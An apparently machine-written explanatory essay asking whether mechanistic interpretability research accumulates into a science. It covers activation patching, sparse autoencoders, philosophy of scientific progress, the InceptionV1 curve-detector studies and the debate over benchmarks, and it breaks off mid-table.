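# Can interpretability findings add up to a science of how AI systems work?

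## What interpretability studies and what it would mean for its findings to accumulate

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It exists because developers do not specify that behaviour directly. They design a training procedure, and the network develops its capabilities during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities.

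Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. In a well-known case, a small network learned modular addition from examples. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network used Fourier transforms, roughly speaking turning the numbers into waves and combining those, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

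The field has produced many findings of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them from a 2014 study of an image network, whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to more complex patterns, to methods that by mid-2024 worked on language models with billions of parameters. These findings may not add up, since later researchers could replace or forget earlier work instead of building on it. Researchers who worry about this disagree over what has to come first: more careful observation, shared tests, better concepts, or practically useful results.

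### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, called the neuron's activation, varies with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a sentence is in French. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons, much as neuroscientists once treated the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the brain. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. So researchers now often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. According to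 the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. Researchers still disagree about how good the evidence for this hypothesis is.

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim produces one behaviour. In language models the components are often attention heads, units that move information from one word's position to another's.

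A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a given property, such as sentence length, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Steering means altering the activations to change the model's output. It shows that the activations affect the output, but an alteration can change behaviour without matching anything the network does on its own.

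Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In probing, researchers start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, they start with the network, break it into parts, propose what each part does and then test the proposal. They often use sparse autoencoders to find the parts and activation patching to test the proposals.

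### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which components change the output. Suppose a language model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". To measure how strongly the model predicts "Mary" over "John", the experimenter usually takes the difference between the two words' logits. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities.

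1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save all the activations. Say the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary does the giving. The model now leans towards "John", and the same difference (Mary minus John) comes out at −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes. Say the difference is now 2.

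Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for a component k, where F is the chosen measure, here the logit difference:

Δ(k) = F(patched at k) − F(corrupted) = 2 − (−1) = 3

A score of 3 means little without a scale, so experimenters commonly divide it by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

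The patch restores 75% of the gap. A second component further along the same chain might also restore 75%, and the shares of all components need not sum to 100%, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of the behaviour happens in the patched component.

The figure also depends on the researcher's choices, including how to measure the effect. If the model had only the two names to pick from, the three logit differences would give "Mary" probabilities of about 95%, 27% and 88%, and on that measure the same patch restores nearly 90% of the gap. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components, and that some ways of corrupting a prompt produce spurious scores by pushing activations outside the network's normal range. High scores alone do not establish that a handful of components form a circuit. Each component must also be necessary,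 meaning that removing it makes the circuit match the full model's behaviour less closely.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching requires researchers to choose components beforehand. Single neurons are a poor choice if they mix unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to learn better components. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and is trained to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few of them.

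Take a layer with 1,000 neurons, so that each input gives a list x of 1,000 activations. The SAE turns x into a longer list f of, say, 16,000 numbers, none of them negative. Each number says how much of one dictionary item to use, and each item is a direction in the original space of activations. Adding up the items in these amounts gives a reconstruction x̂. Training then adjusts the SAE to make the following loss small:

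L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum that follows is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every item the SAE uses, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the task would be nearly pointless, because 16,000 items can be combined in infinitely many ways to match 1,000 numbers exactly, and nothing would favour one way over another. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few items, on the assumption that each input contains only a few of the features the network can represent.

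Researchers then label an item by looking at which inputs switch it on. The loss doesn't reward an item for making sense to a person or for being something the original network computes with, so both claims need separate evidence. Lan and colleagues mention one way the labels go wrong, called feature absorption, in which an item that seems to stand for a concept may fail to switch on for some instances of it.

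### What counts as progress

Almost any active field is cumulative in the weak sense that its findings grow in number every year. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. That catalogue is useful, but findings accumulate in the stronger sense only if later work builds on them, and here the record is mixed. SAEs draw directly on decades of research into sparse coding, some of it from neuroscience in the 1990s. But the survey says only that the search for circuits in large language models "resonates" with efforts in the 1990s to extract simple step-by-step machines from an older kind of network. The two efforts could be similar even if later researchers had to rediscover what earlier ones had found.

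Philosophers have long argued about what makes a change in science an improvement. Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* illustrates the difficulty with theories of the atom. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Thomson found electrons inside them, and Rutherford concluded that most of an atom's mass is in its nucleus. Bohr revised Rutherford's model, and Schrödinger replaced Bohr's half-quantum theory with a fully quantum one. Most people would call every step progress, but at least the theories up to Bohr's are strictly speaking false, so progress can't simply be the discovery of one truth after another. One response, which goes back to Karl Popper, is that each theory came closer to the truth than the last, although nobody has found an uncontroversial way to measure closeness.

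Alexander Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, defends the view closest to everyday talk of accumulation, that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Knowledge here must be both true and justified. Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, illustrates the need for justification with N-rays, a nonexistent kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot and a number of his colleagues convinced themselves they had seen. If rays just like the ones Blondlot described had happened to exist, his belief would have been true, but Bird argues that his science would still have been no good, because his methods gave him no reason to hold that belief. On the atom, Bird answers that a false theory can entail weaker claims that are true, and that scientists come to know these weaker claims.

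Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved. Laudan argues in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that later theories often fail to keep all the explanatory successes of earlier ones, but that science still progresses if they solve a larger number of important problems. If he is right, interpretability could progress while discarding many of its current findings. The standard objection is that this account leaves out truth. Nicole d'Oresme, a medieval scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory explaining how would count as solving a problem even though the effect isn't real. Laudan accepts that his account does not require truth. He thinks truth is no use as a goal because scientists cannot tell whether a theory is true or even nearly true.

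On Dellsén's own account, science progresses when understanding increases. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative at the time, so it may not have counted as knowledge, but it was surely progress. Conversely, scientists could establish that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the local stork population without understanding anything more than before. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) argues that understanding something requires an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what it does not depend on. For a weight on a spring, such a model would show that the acceleration depends on the mass and not on the volume. Scientists then make progress when they make public results that anyone can use to improve their model.

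Dellsén also separates what constitutes progress from what merely promotes it. A new concept, for instance, arguably only promotes progress, by helping someone state a better theory later. This distinction matters in interpretability because so many of its papers introduce tools. By this standard, a new kind of SAE would only promote progress until somebody explained something with it. Bird would presumably want the explanation checked too, and his demand for justification seems right for interpretability, where plausible explanations are easy to produce.

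### Research before and after a paradigm

These accounts don't explain how researchers come to be able to build on one another's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, Popper, Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend agreed that science does not grow just by adding new truths to old ones, except perhaps during the periods Kuhn called normal science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says such a period begins when a community comes to share a paradigm. A paradigm is an achievement, with its concepts, methods and model solutions, that is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

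Without a paradigm, Kuhn thought, every fact looks about as relevant as every other. The natural histories of heat that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century list heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which nobody could explain for a long time. Such histories also left out facts that seemed irrelevant. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce seemed mechanical to observers, not electrical.

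Kuhn's main example is the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters, even though most of them read each other's work. Some took attraction and the charge that comes from rubbing as basic, and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much beyond the simplest effects of conduction, the passage of electricity through a material. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

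Investigators who thought electricity was a fluid had the idea of bottling it. This led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most persuasive argument for his theory of electricity. The theory accounted for nearly all the known electrical effects about equally well, though it never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Once electricians accepted it, they could stop arguing about foundations, build special equipment and study selected effects in far more detail.

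One disagreement remained, over the number of electrical fluids. Franklin had proposed one, and in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two. Electricians were divided for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, treated them as equivalent, and went on working.

Kuhn thought people could do useful work without a paradigm. Newton, for example, drew on the concepts and techniques of the competing schools of optics that came before him. Evidence is also not the only reason a field comes to agree, since by Kuhn's account the profession ignores those who hold on to the old views. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their field has a paradigm yet, or needs a different one.

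### Four tests of accumulation

Asking whether a field's findings accumulate does not require settling the philosophers' disagreement. Their accounts and Kuhn's history suggest four things to check in the published record.

Bird's demand for justification implies that a result should be repeatable. If nobody can get a finding a second time, the fact that someone got it once is poor grounds for believing it. But "repetition" covers different exercises, and people who say that a result "replicates" may mean any of them.

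| | What stays the same | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Code, data and model | Nothing that should matter | A mistake, or a step left out of the write-up |
| Replication | The claim, and the model it is about | The run, the team or the sample | The claim may rest on chance or on one team's choices |
| Generalisation | The kind of claim | The model, the task or the conditions | The claim has a limit |

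In the patching example, a colleague who runs the original code and gets 75% again has reproduced the result. A colleague who writes new code and new sentences about other people and shops, and finds that the same component restores about as much, has replicated it. A colleague who tries a different language model is testing whether the result generalises. Training a second SAE on the same activations from a new random start is an independent run, so it counts as replication rather than reproduction, even if only the random seed in the code has changed.

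For findings to accumulate, disputes between rival explanations should get resolved. Electrical researchers before Franklin had many theories and experiments, but no school had a way to get the others to accept its results as evidence. A dispute can be resolved by evidence that favours one side. It can also be resolved when both sides recognise that no test can distinguish their explanations and that nothing they want to do depends on the answer, as in the dispute over whether electricity was one fluid or two. A dispute that ends because one side stops publishing has not been resolved in either way.

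Researchers should learn how far a result holds in other models, because otherwise they have to start over with each new one. A circuit that exists in only one small network can still be part of a cumulative science if people know that it exists only there. This fits Dellsén's notion of understanding. The simple formula for the spring ignores friction, and someone who also knows when friction matters understands more than someone who knows only the formula.

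Finally, later work should use the result as a premise, meaning that its conclusions depend on the result being true. Citation alone doesn't show this, because a paper may cite an earlier circuit only as background or as an example, and its conclusions would still hold if that circuit turned out to be wrong. Lan and colleagues want auditing systems that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, which would make these links easy to see. At present, one mostly has to read the papers to find them. Use as a premise is also weak evidence of accumulation unless the result has held up when repeated, since a community can build on a mistake for as long as nobody checks it.

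## The view that careful observation comes first

Some interpretability researchers accept that their field has no paradigm yet and conclude that they should spend more time looking at networks before they settle on measurements or theories. They see interpretability as an early-stage natural science, much like biology soon after the invention of the microscope. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known statement of this view.

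By their account, microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a collection of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and it still gave biologists a new kind of thing to study. Olah and colleagues hoped that close study of single neurons and weights would do the same for neural networks, and they offered three claims on which a field might be built:

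- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in the space of activations, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The name for this claim is universality.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and took Theodor Schwann as their model. In 1839 Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think a strong claim is worth stating clearly even if it may turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third did. They admitted that their own evidence for universality was anecdotal. If universality is false, they wrote, researchers will have to concentrate on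 a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

*Zoom In* also proposes a standard for judging such work. Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by a benchmark, and others wanted to test them on users. Both mostly measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred to make falsifiable claims about a particular network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Such claims are rigorous, but a claim about one circuit covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually break claims about the whole network down into claims about circuits.

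### The risk of measuring too early

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, explain why they would not start with numbers. They often see papers that define a score, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Careful measurement achieves little if the score doesn't track the property. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation. When plotted, one is a loose straight line, another is a smooth curve, and in the other two a single stray point distorts or even creates the correlation. The plots make these differences obvious, while calculating the correlation more precisely would not reveal them.

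They had made a similar mistake themselves. They tried a new sparsity penalty for dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and the summary scores looked promising. They discovered that the scores were misleading only when they inspected the learned features by eye.

The danger is smaller in a mature field, where researchers usually know the few competing hypotheses and can choose a measurement that would distinguish between them. But a nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no measurement designed to choose between the listed sources would have added the missing one. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in the same position as that physicist. They don't object to quantitative work, but they want measures to come from observation and researchers to treat new ones with suspicion.

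Olah and Jermyn also argue that some observations need no statistics. Hooke's cells were too intricate to have come from noise or a flaw in the lens. His drawing would show something real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. They use the term "signal of structure" for a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study, even if nobody yet understands it.

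### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

The most thorough work in this style concerns InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer, each of which seems to respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. They expected this to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves because these are a small step beyond edges, which almost all researchers accepted that networks detect. Many doubted that single neurons detect things like ears or faces, and some thought that networks respond mainly to texture.

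The paper distinguishes several claims that people combine when they say that a neuron detects curves. The curve itself must make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The neuron should respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it should have no other important function. Together, the ten neurons should respond to curves in every orientation.

Feature visualisation is the main evidence for the claim about cause. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the neuron fire more strongly. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. But the method finds only the most extreme stimulus, and a neuron might respond to something quite different in ordinary photographs.

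So the team also looked at photographs, concentrating on a neuron labelled 3b:379. Many of the images that excited it most were of clocks, which raised the possibility that it was a clock detector. They could check this exactly, because the sum z inside a neuron splits into separate terms:

z = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b

Each term wᵢaᵢ, a weight times an activation, is the exact contribution of one neuron in the previous layer, and b is a constant. When the team turned these contributions back into images, they found that the curves in the photographs had made the neuron fire.

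Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The images that activated the neuron most strongly were almost all curves. Weak activations were harder to interpret. The neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly, and most of the images Cammarata would have called curves activate it weakly or not at all.

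The paper addresses this by weighting each firing by its strength. Suppose a neuron fires 90 times at strength 10 and 3 times at strength 300. The strong firings make up about 3% of the cases but half of the total output, 900 out of 1,800. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team suggested that labelling errors and noisy images explain the rest. The attribution images gave some support for this, because they showed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. After labelling hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust his eyes on the faint ones. Still, the explanation for close to half of the neuron's output depends on the team's own reading of those attribution images.

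Drawings gave the team more control. The best artificial curves raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. A sharp angle produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. When they rotated photographs, each neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

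These experiments make up for each other's weaknesses. Feature visualisation tests what causes the neuron to fire, but only at extreme activations. Photographs show its typical behaviour, but a curve in a photograph may be part of a clock, so it is unclear which one the neuron is responding to. Drawings separate curves from clocks, but they are unlike anything the network saw in training. A mistaken account of the neuron would have to fit the results of all three.

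### Building a copy by hand

The weights provide a different sort of evidence. *Zoom In* shows the five-by-five grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the later one with negative weights in the same places. The later neuron therefore fires when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one.

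If this account is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports doing so. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The program followed the team's understanding of the algorithm rather than copying the learned weights. When the team showed both sets of neurons the same artificial curves, the handmade ones responded much as the learned ones did across a range of sizes and orientations, though they were less robust to changes of colour and texture.

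This is a demanding check, because they could not have worked out what numbers to write down from a vague or merely plausible story. It shows that the algorithm they described is enough to produce most of the behaviour, though the original network may also do other things. *Zoom In* acknowledges that the real circuit contains many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

Olah's talk also gives an example of predicting what an edit to a network will do. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals. By then the team thought they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Olah added that no one understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

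### Complete access and its limits

Biologists could not have run most of these experiments on an animal. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why networks are much easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. The researcher also knows every connection and its strength, whereas neuroscientists struggle even to map which cells are connected. Researchers can also switch off a neuron or change a single weight.

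There is also less to study in an artificial vision network than in the human visual system. InceptionV1 applies the same detector at every position in an image, so one description covers thousands of copies. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early visual layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

The greatest advantage for a cumulative science may be that everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting cell in somebody else's monkey will never record from that cell, but anyone can examine neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1, which Olah and his collaborators called a car detector. Olah describes a shared web of thousands of such "footholds" from which researchers could explore the rest of the network.

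Yet all this access has not produced understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the situation a peculiar reversal of the sciences. Physicists observe something like the weather and look for mathematics that describes it. Interpretability researchers already have the mathematics, since a network is a function they can write out in full, and they run experiments to find out what it means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe and still couldn't explain the larger patterns. The variables that would explain the network's behaviour are usually not its neurons or weights, so researchers have to propose them and look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

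Neuroscientists have also warned about this. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's report on the Cosyne conference, describes a keynote in which Olah urged neuroscientists to help study language models. The attendee agreed that models are easier to study than brains, but recalled two papers, one concluding that a biologist could not understand a radio and the other that a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had used a simulated microprocessor, so they could record and alter whatever they liked, as researchers can with language models. The attendee answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

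People who hold the observational view take this as a reason to keep observing. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah, compared making a generative AI system to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure. In *Interpretability* (August 2026), Josh Batson of Anthropic likened trained networks to living things, full of accidents from their history as well as robust structures. His team had found many such phenomena and traced some to particular parts of a model. He also said the field lacks a strong theory of why these structures arise, so the descriptive stage was not over six years after *Zoom In*.

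### Seeing what one expects

Qualitative judgement can be badly mistaken. Blondlot and his colleagues judged the effects of N-rays by eye, and the rays turned out not to exist. A researcher who expects to find a curve detector may similarly take a blurry image as evidence of one.

This worry applies especially to feature visualisation. An article by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems describes how researchers repeatedly adjusted the method to produce images that people could understand. Without constraints, the method tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns, because neurons often respond strongly to them. Researchers suppress these patterns by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, so some of what looks meaningful in the result may come from the constraints.

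Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. To guard against this, they ask where else a pattern could have come from. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, fail this test because much of their striking structure comes from the original image. By the same reasoning, a feature visualisation made with strong constraints needs support from other evidence. The weights between curve detectors pass more easily, since nobody designed them to look like curves. Olah and Jermyn still claim only that something real is present in those weights, and accept that people could disagree about what it is.

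People who hold this view support the interpretation by pointing to the variety of the evidence. The drawings and the handmade circuit do not depend on whether a feature visualisation looks convincing. The blind labelling is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because although Cammarata couldn't see the activations, he knew the hypothesis and defined a curve by its resemblance to the neuron's feature visualisation. An outsider with a different definition would have been a better judge. Some cases also require a judgement that experiments can't settle. A neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until the team noticed that it fired for the tops of cups and pans. The team cites this neuron as an example of how subjective interpretability can be.

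A further reply is that researchers have found things they did not expect. They could easily have imagined curve detectors in a network, because these were already known from the visual cortex of animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated these neurons and at first found them confusing. Such discoveries show that expectation does not determine everything researchers see, although it could still influence any particular interpretation.

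The ten neurons in the curve-detector work were supposed to cover all orientations, but the team's own plot showed two large gaps. The team noted that other neurons, each responding to curves in two orientations, partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors in the gaps, which researchers could not have seen by examining one neuron at a time. The later researchers knew where to look because the earlier study had mapped the known detectors.

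## The view that shared tests and standards come first

Other researchers want the field to agree on tests before it explores much further. Interpretability researchers mostly check their explanations in ways they devised themselves, so readers struggle to compare papers or to tell which methods to trust.

Models that make predictions about DNA show what can go wrong, because biologists already know some of the right answers. According to the position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026), most studies in this area apply a single interpretability method and report a few cases where it worked. The paper compares several methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction, which a study using only one method would not have revealed. They also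 often missed stretches of DNA that biologists know are important. Researchers have few known answers of this kind for language models, so such mistakes are probably harder to catch there.

The demand for standards goes back at least to 2017, when Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called for a rigorous science of interpretable machine learning. They proposed testing explanations on people doing a real task, on people doing a simplified one, or with a numerical proxy that requires no people. Stephen Casper took up the demand in 2023. He looked at the four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, that had "interpretability" in the title, and thought none had evaluated its methods in a way that would convince an engineer. The sample is tiny, but he did not handpick it. He objected especially that researchers invent a new evaluation for each paper, which lets them choose a measure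 that makes their method look good.

Casper gives the example of a neuron whose feature visualisation looks like a dog. The visualisation gives the researcher only a hypothesis. Casper would be satisfied if removing the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, and changed nothing else. It would not be enough for him that the neuron responded more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. Olah's experiment with the detector for right-facing heads comes close to meeting Casper's standard, so people on both sides can agree about what good evidence for one neuron looks like. They disagree more about whether the field should already be comparing methods on common tests.

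### Who gets a hearing

In 2026 Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, argued for benchmarks on social grounds. If a field has benchmarks, someone whose unorthodox idea does well on one will probably get a hearing. Without them, he thinks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. A field that delays benchmarks to protect new ideas may therefore protect the ideas of people who are already well known instead.

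Potts has some sympathy with the free exploration that Olah and Jermyn defend, but linguistics has made him wary of it. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" rather than a theory, and linguists joke that it is still a program after thirty years of intense study.

He also accepts that benchmarks can keep people working on variations of old ideas. He proposes making benchmarks cheap and replacing them often, so that one that rewards the wrong thing does so only briefly. He and his colleagues built AxBench, which compares ways of steering language models, in a few months on a very small budget. He thinks Anthropic could produce a new version every week without noticing the cost.

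This would preserve the freedom to explore, but it would make results harder to accumulate. If one method scores 60 on last month's test and another scores 70 on this month's, nobody knows which is better until someone runs the older method on the new test. And if the richest company wrote the tests, it could again decide whose work gets attention, based on its own view of what matters. Cheap benchmarks would help outsiders most if outsiders wrote some of them, as Potts's group did.

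### The rush to sparse autoencoders

Potts's main example of fashion is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). From about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, by his estimate, people talked as if SAEs were all of interpretability, and he met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. He thinks the rush began with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude mentioned the bridge in every answer. Anthropic did not compare this with asking the model to talk about the bridge. In August 2024 Potts wrote that the field was converging on SAEs prematurely, since they had no record of success that justified dropping the alternatives. SAEs were also expensive, and he estimates that the computing to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, would cost more than $200,000.

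The field then turned against SAEs just as abruptly. Potts says most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders started to criticise the method, and he calls both shifts irrational.

His starting date marks a surge of attention, but the work began earlier. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, had trained SAEs on two small language models. The SAEs' features scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability than features from rival ways of splitting up activations, except in the final layers. So by 2024 enthusiasts had some evidence that people could make sense of the features, but it did not show that SAEs did any practical job better than a simpler method.

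The claim about ignored criticism fits the record less well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues noted that researchers had published few negative results on practical tasks. They also listed some positive results, such as using SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, although each of these studies looked at a single example and some made weak comparisons. So for most of the boom, researchers had little negative evidence of this kind to ignore.

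*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly fooled the researchers. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they found a strong baseline, meaning a good simpler method to compare against.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had also made scaling SAEs and studying their basic science its two main goals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team later reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and they gave basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The influential insiders were producing much of the evidence themselves, so it is hard to separate the effect of their reputations from the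 effect of their data.

The retreat was also only partial. Anthropic moved on to transcoders, which learn a sparse version of the computation in part of a network rather than of its activations. Potts grants that transcoders share the philosophy behind SAEs. He has a stake in the argument, because he helped develop both a competing family of methods and AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. SAE researchers have since published a reply to AxBench.

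Still, the episode supports a narrower version of his argument. Simple probes were available long before the boom. If researchers had routinely compared new methods with them, they would probably have discovered sooner that SAEs were weak on such tasks.

### An earlier sparse autoencoder

Potts also thinks SAE researchers gave too little credit to earlier work. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) had applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words. Each vector contained 300 numbers, none of which meant much to a person. SPINE turned these into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1, only a few of which were meant to be high for any given word.

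Its loss combined the reconstruction error with two sparsity penalties. One penalised items whose average activation exceeded a target, but an item could avoid this penalty by being weakly active for every word. The other therefore added up z(1 − z) over all activations z. This term is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5, so it pushes each item to be either fully on or fully off. Subramanian and colleagues also tried penalising the sum of the activations, as many later SAE researchers did, but this produced less coherent items at the same reconstruction error. A result from word vectors may not hold inside a large language model, but this one would have been useful to researchers who later looked for alternatives to that penalty.

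SPINE came from a literature that already had a shared test, word intrusion, which researchers had devised in 2009 for a different kind of model. A person sees the four words that activate an item most strongly, mixed with one intruder, and tries to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 23% and 26% of the time with two sets of ordinary word vectors, 28% and 42% with an earlier sparse method, and 68% and 75% with SPINE. The comparison somewhat favored SPINE, since the team had tuned it for coherence and ran the earlier method with settings chosen for another purpose. Even so, readers could see which method did better on a test that neither team had invented.

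Some later researchers knew of this work. Anthropic researchers who applied SAEs to a small language model in 2023 cited SPINE, and one of them, Adly Templeton, had written an undergraduate thesis on sparse word vectors (2020). Cunningham's group seems to have known less of the older literature. When a reader sent a list of papers on related ways to make networks sparse or interpretable, a member of the group replied that it "suggests a big hole in my knowledge". He had searched for ways to decompose activations and found little beyond one earlier study. SPINE was at best part of the background to the SAE boom, and its finding about penalties doesn't seem to have guided the later work.

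### What a claim would have to satisfy

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and on new inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to forecast what the model will do under conditions nobody has tried.

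They illustrate the standards with a model that translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must have a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron active for all of them might represent "doctor" or "male", and no sentence like those in the training data could show which. Only the first interpretation would mean the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a female doctor could distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if it represents "doctor" and inactive if it represents "male".

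Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods by these standards:

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
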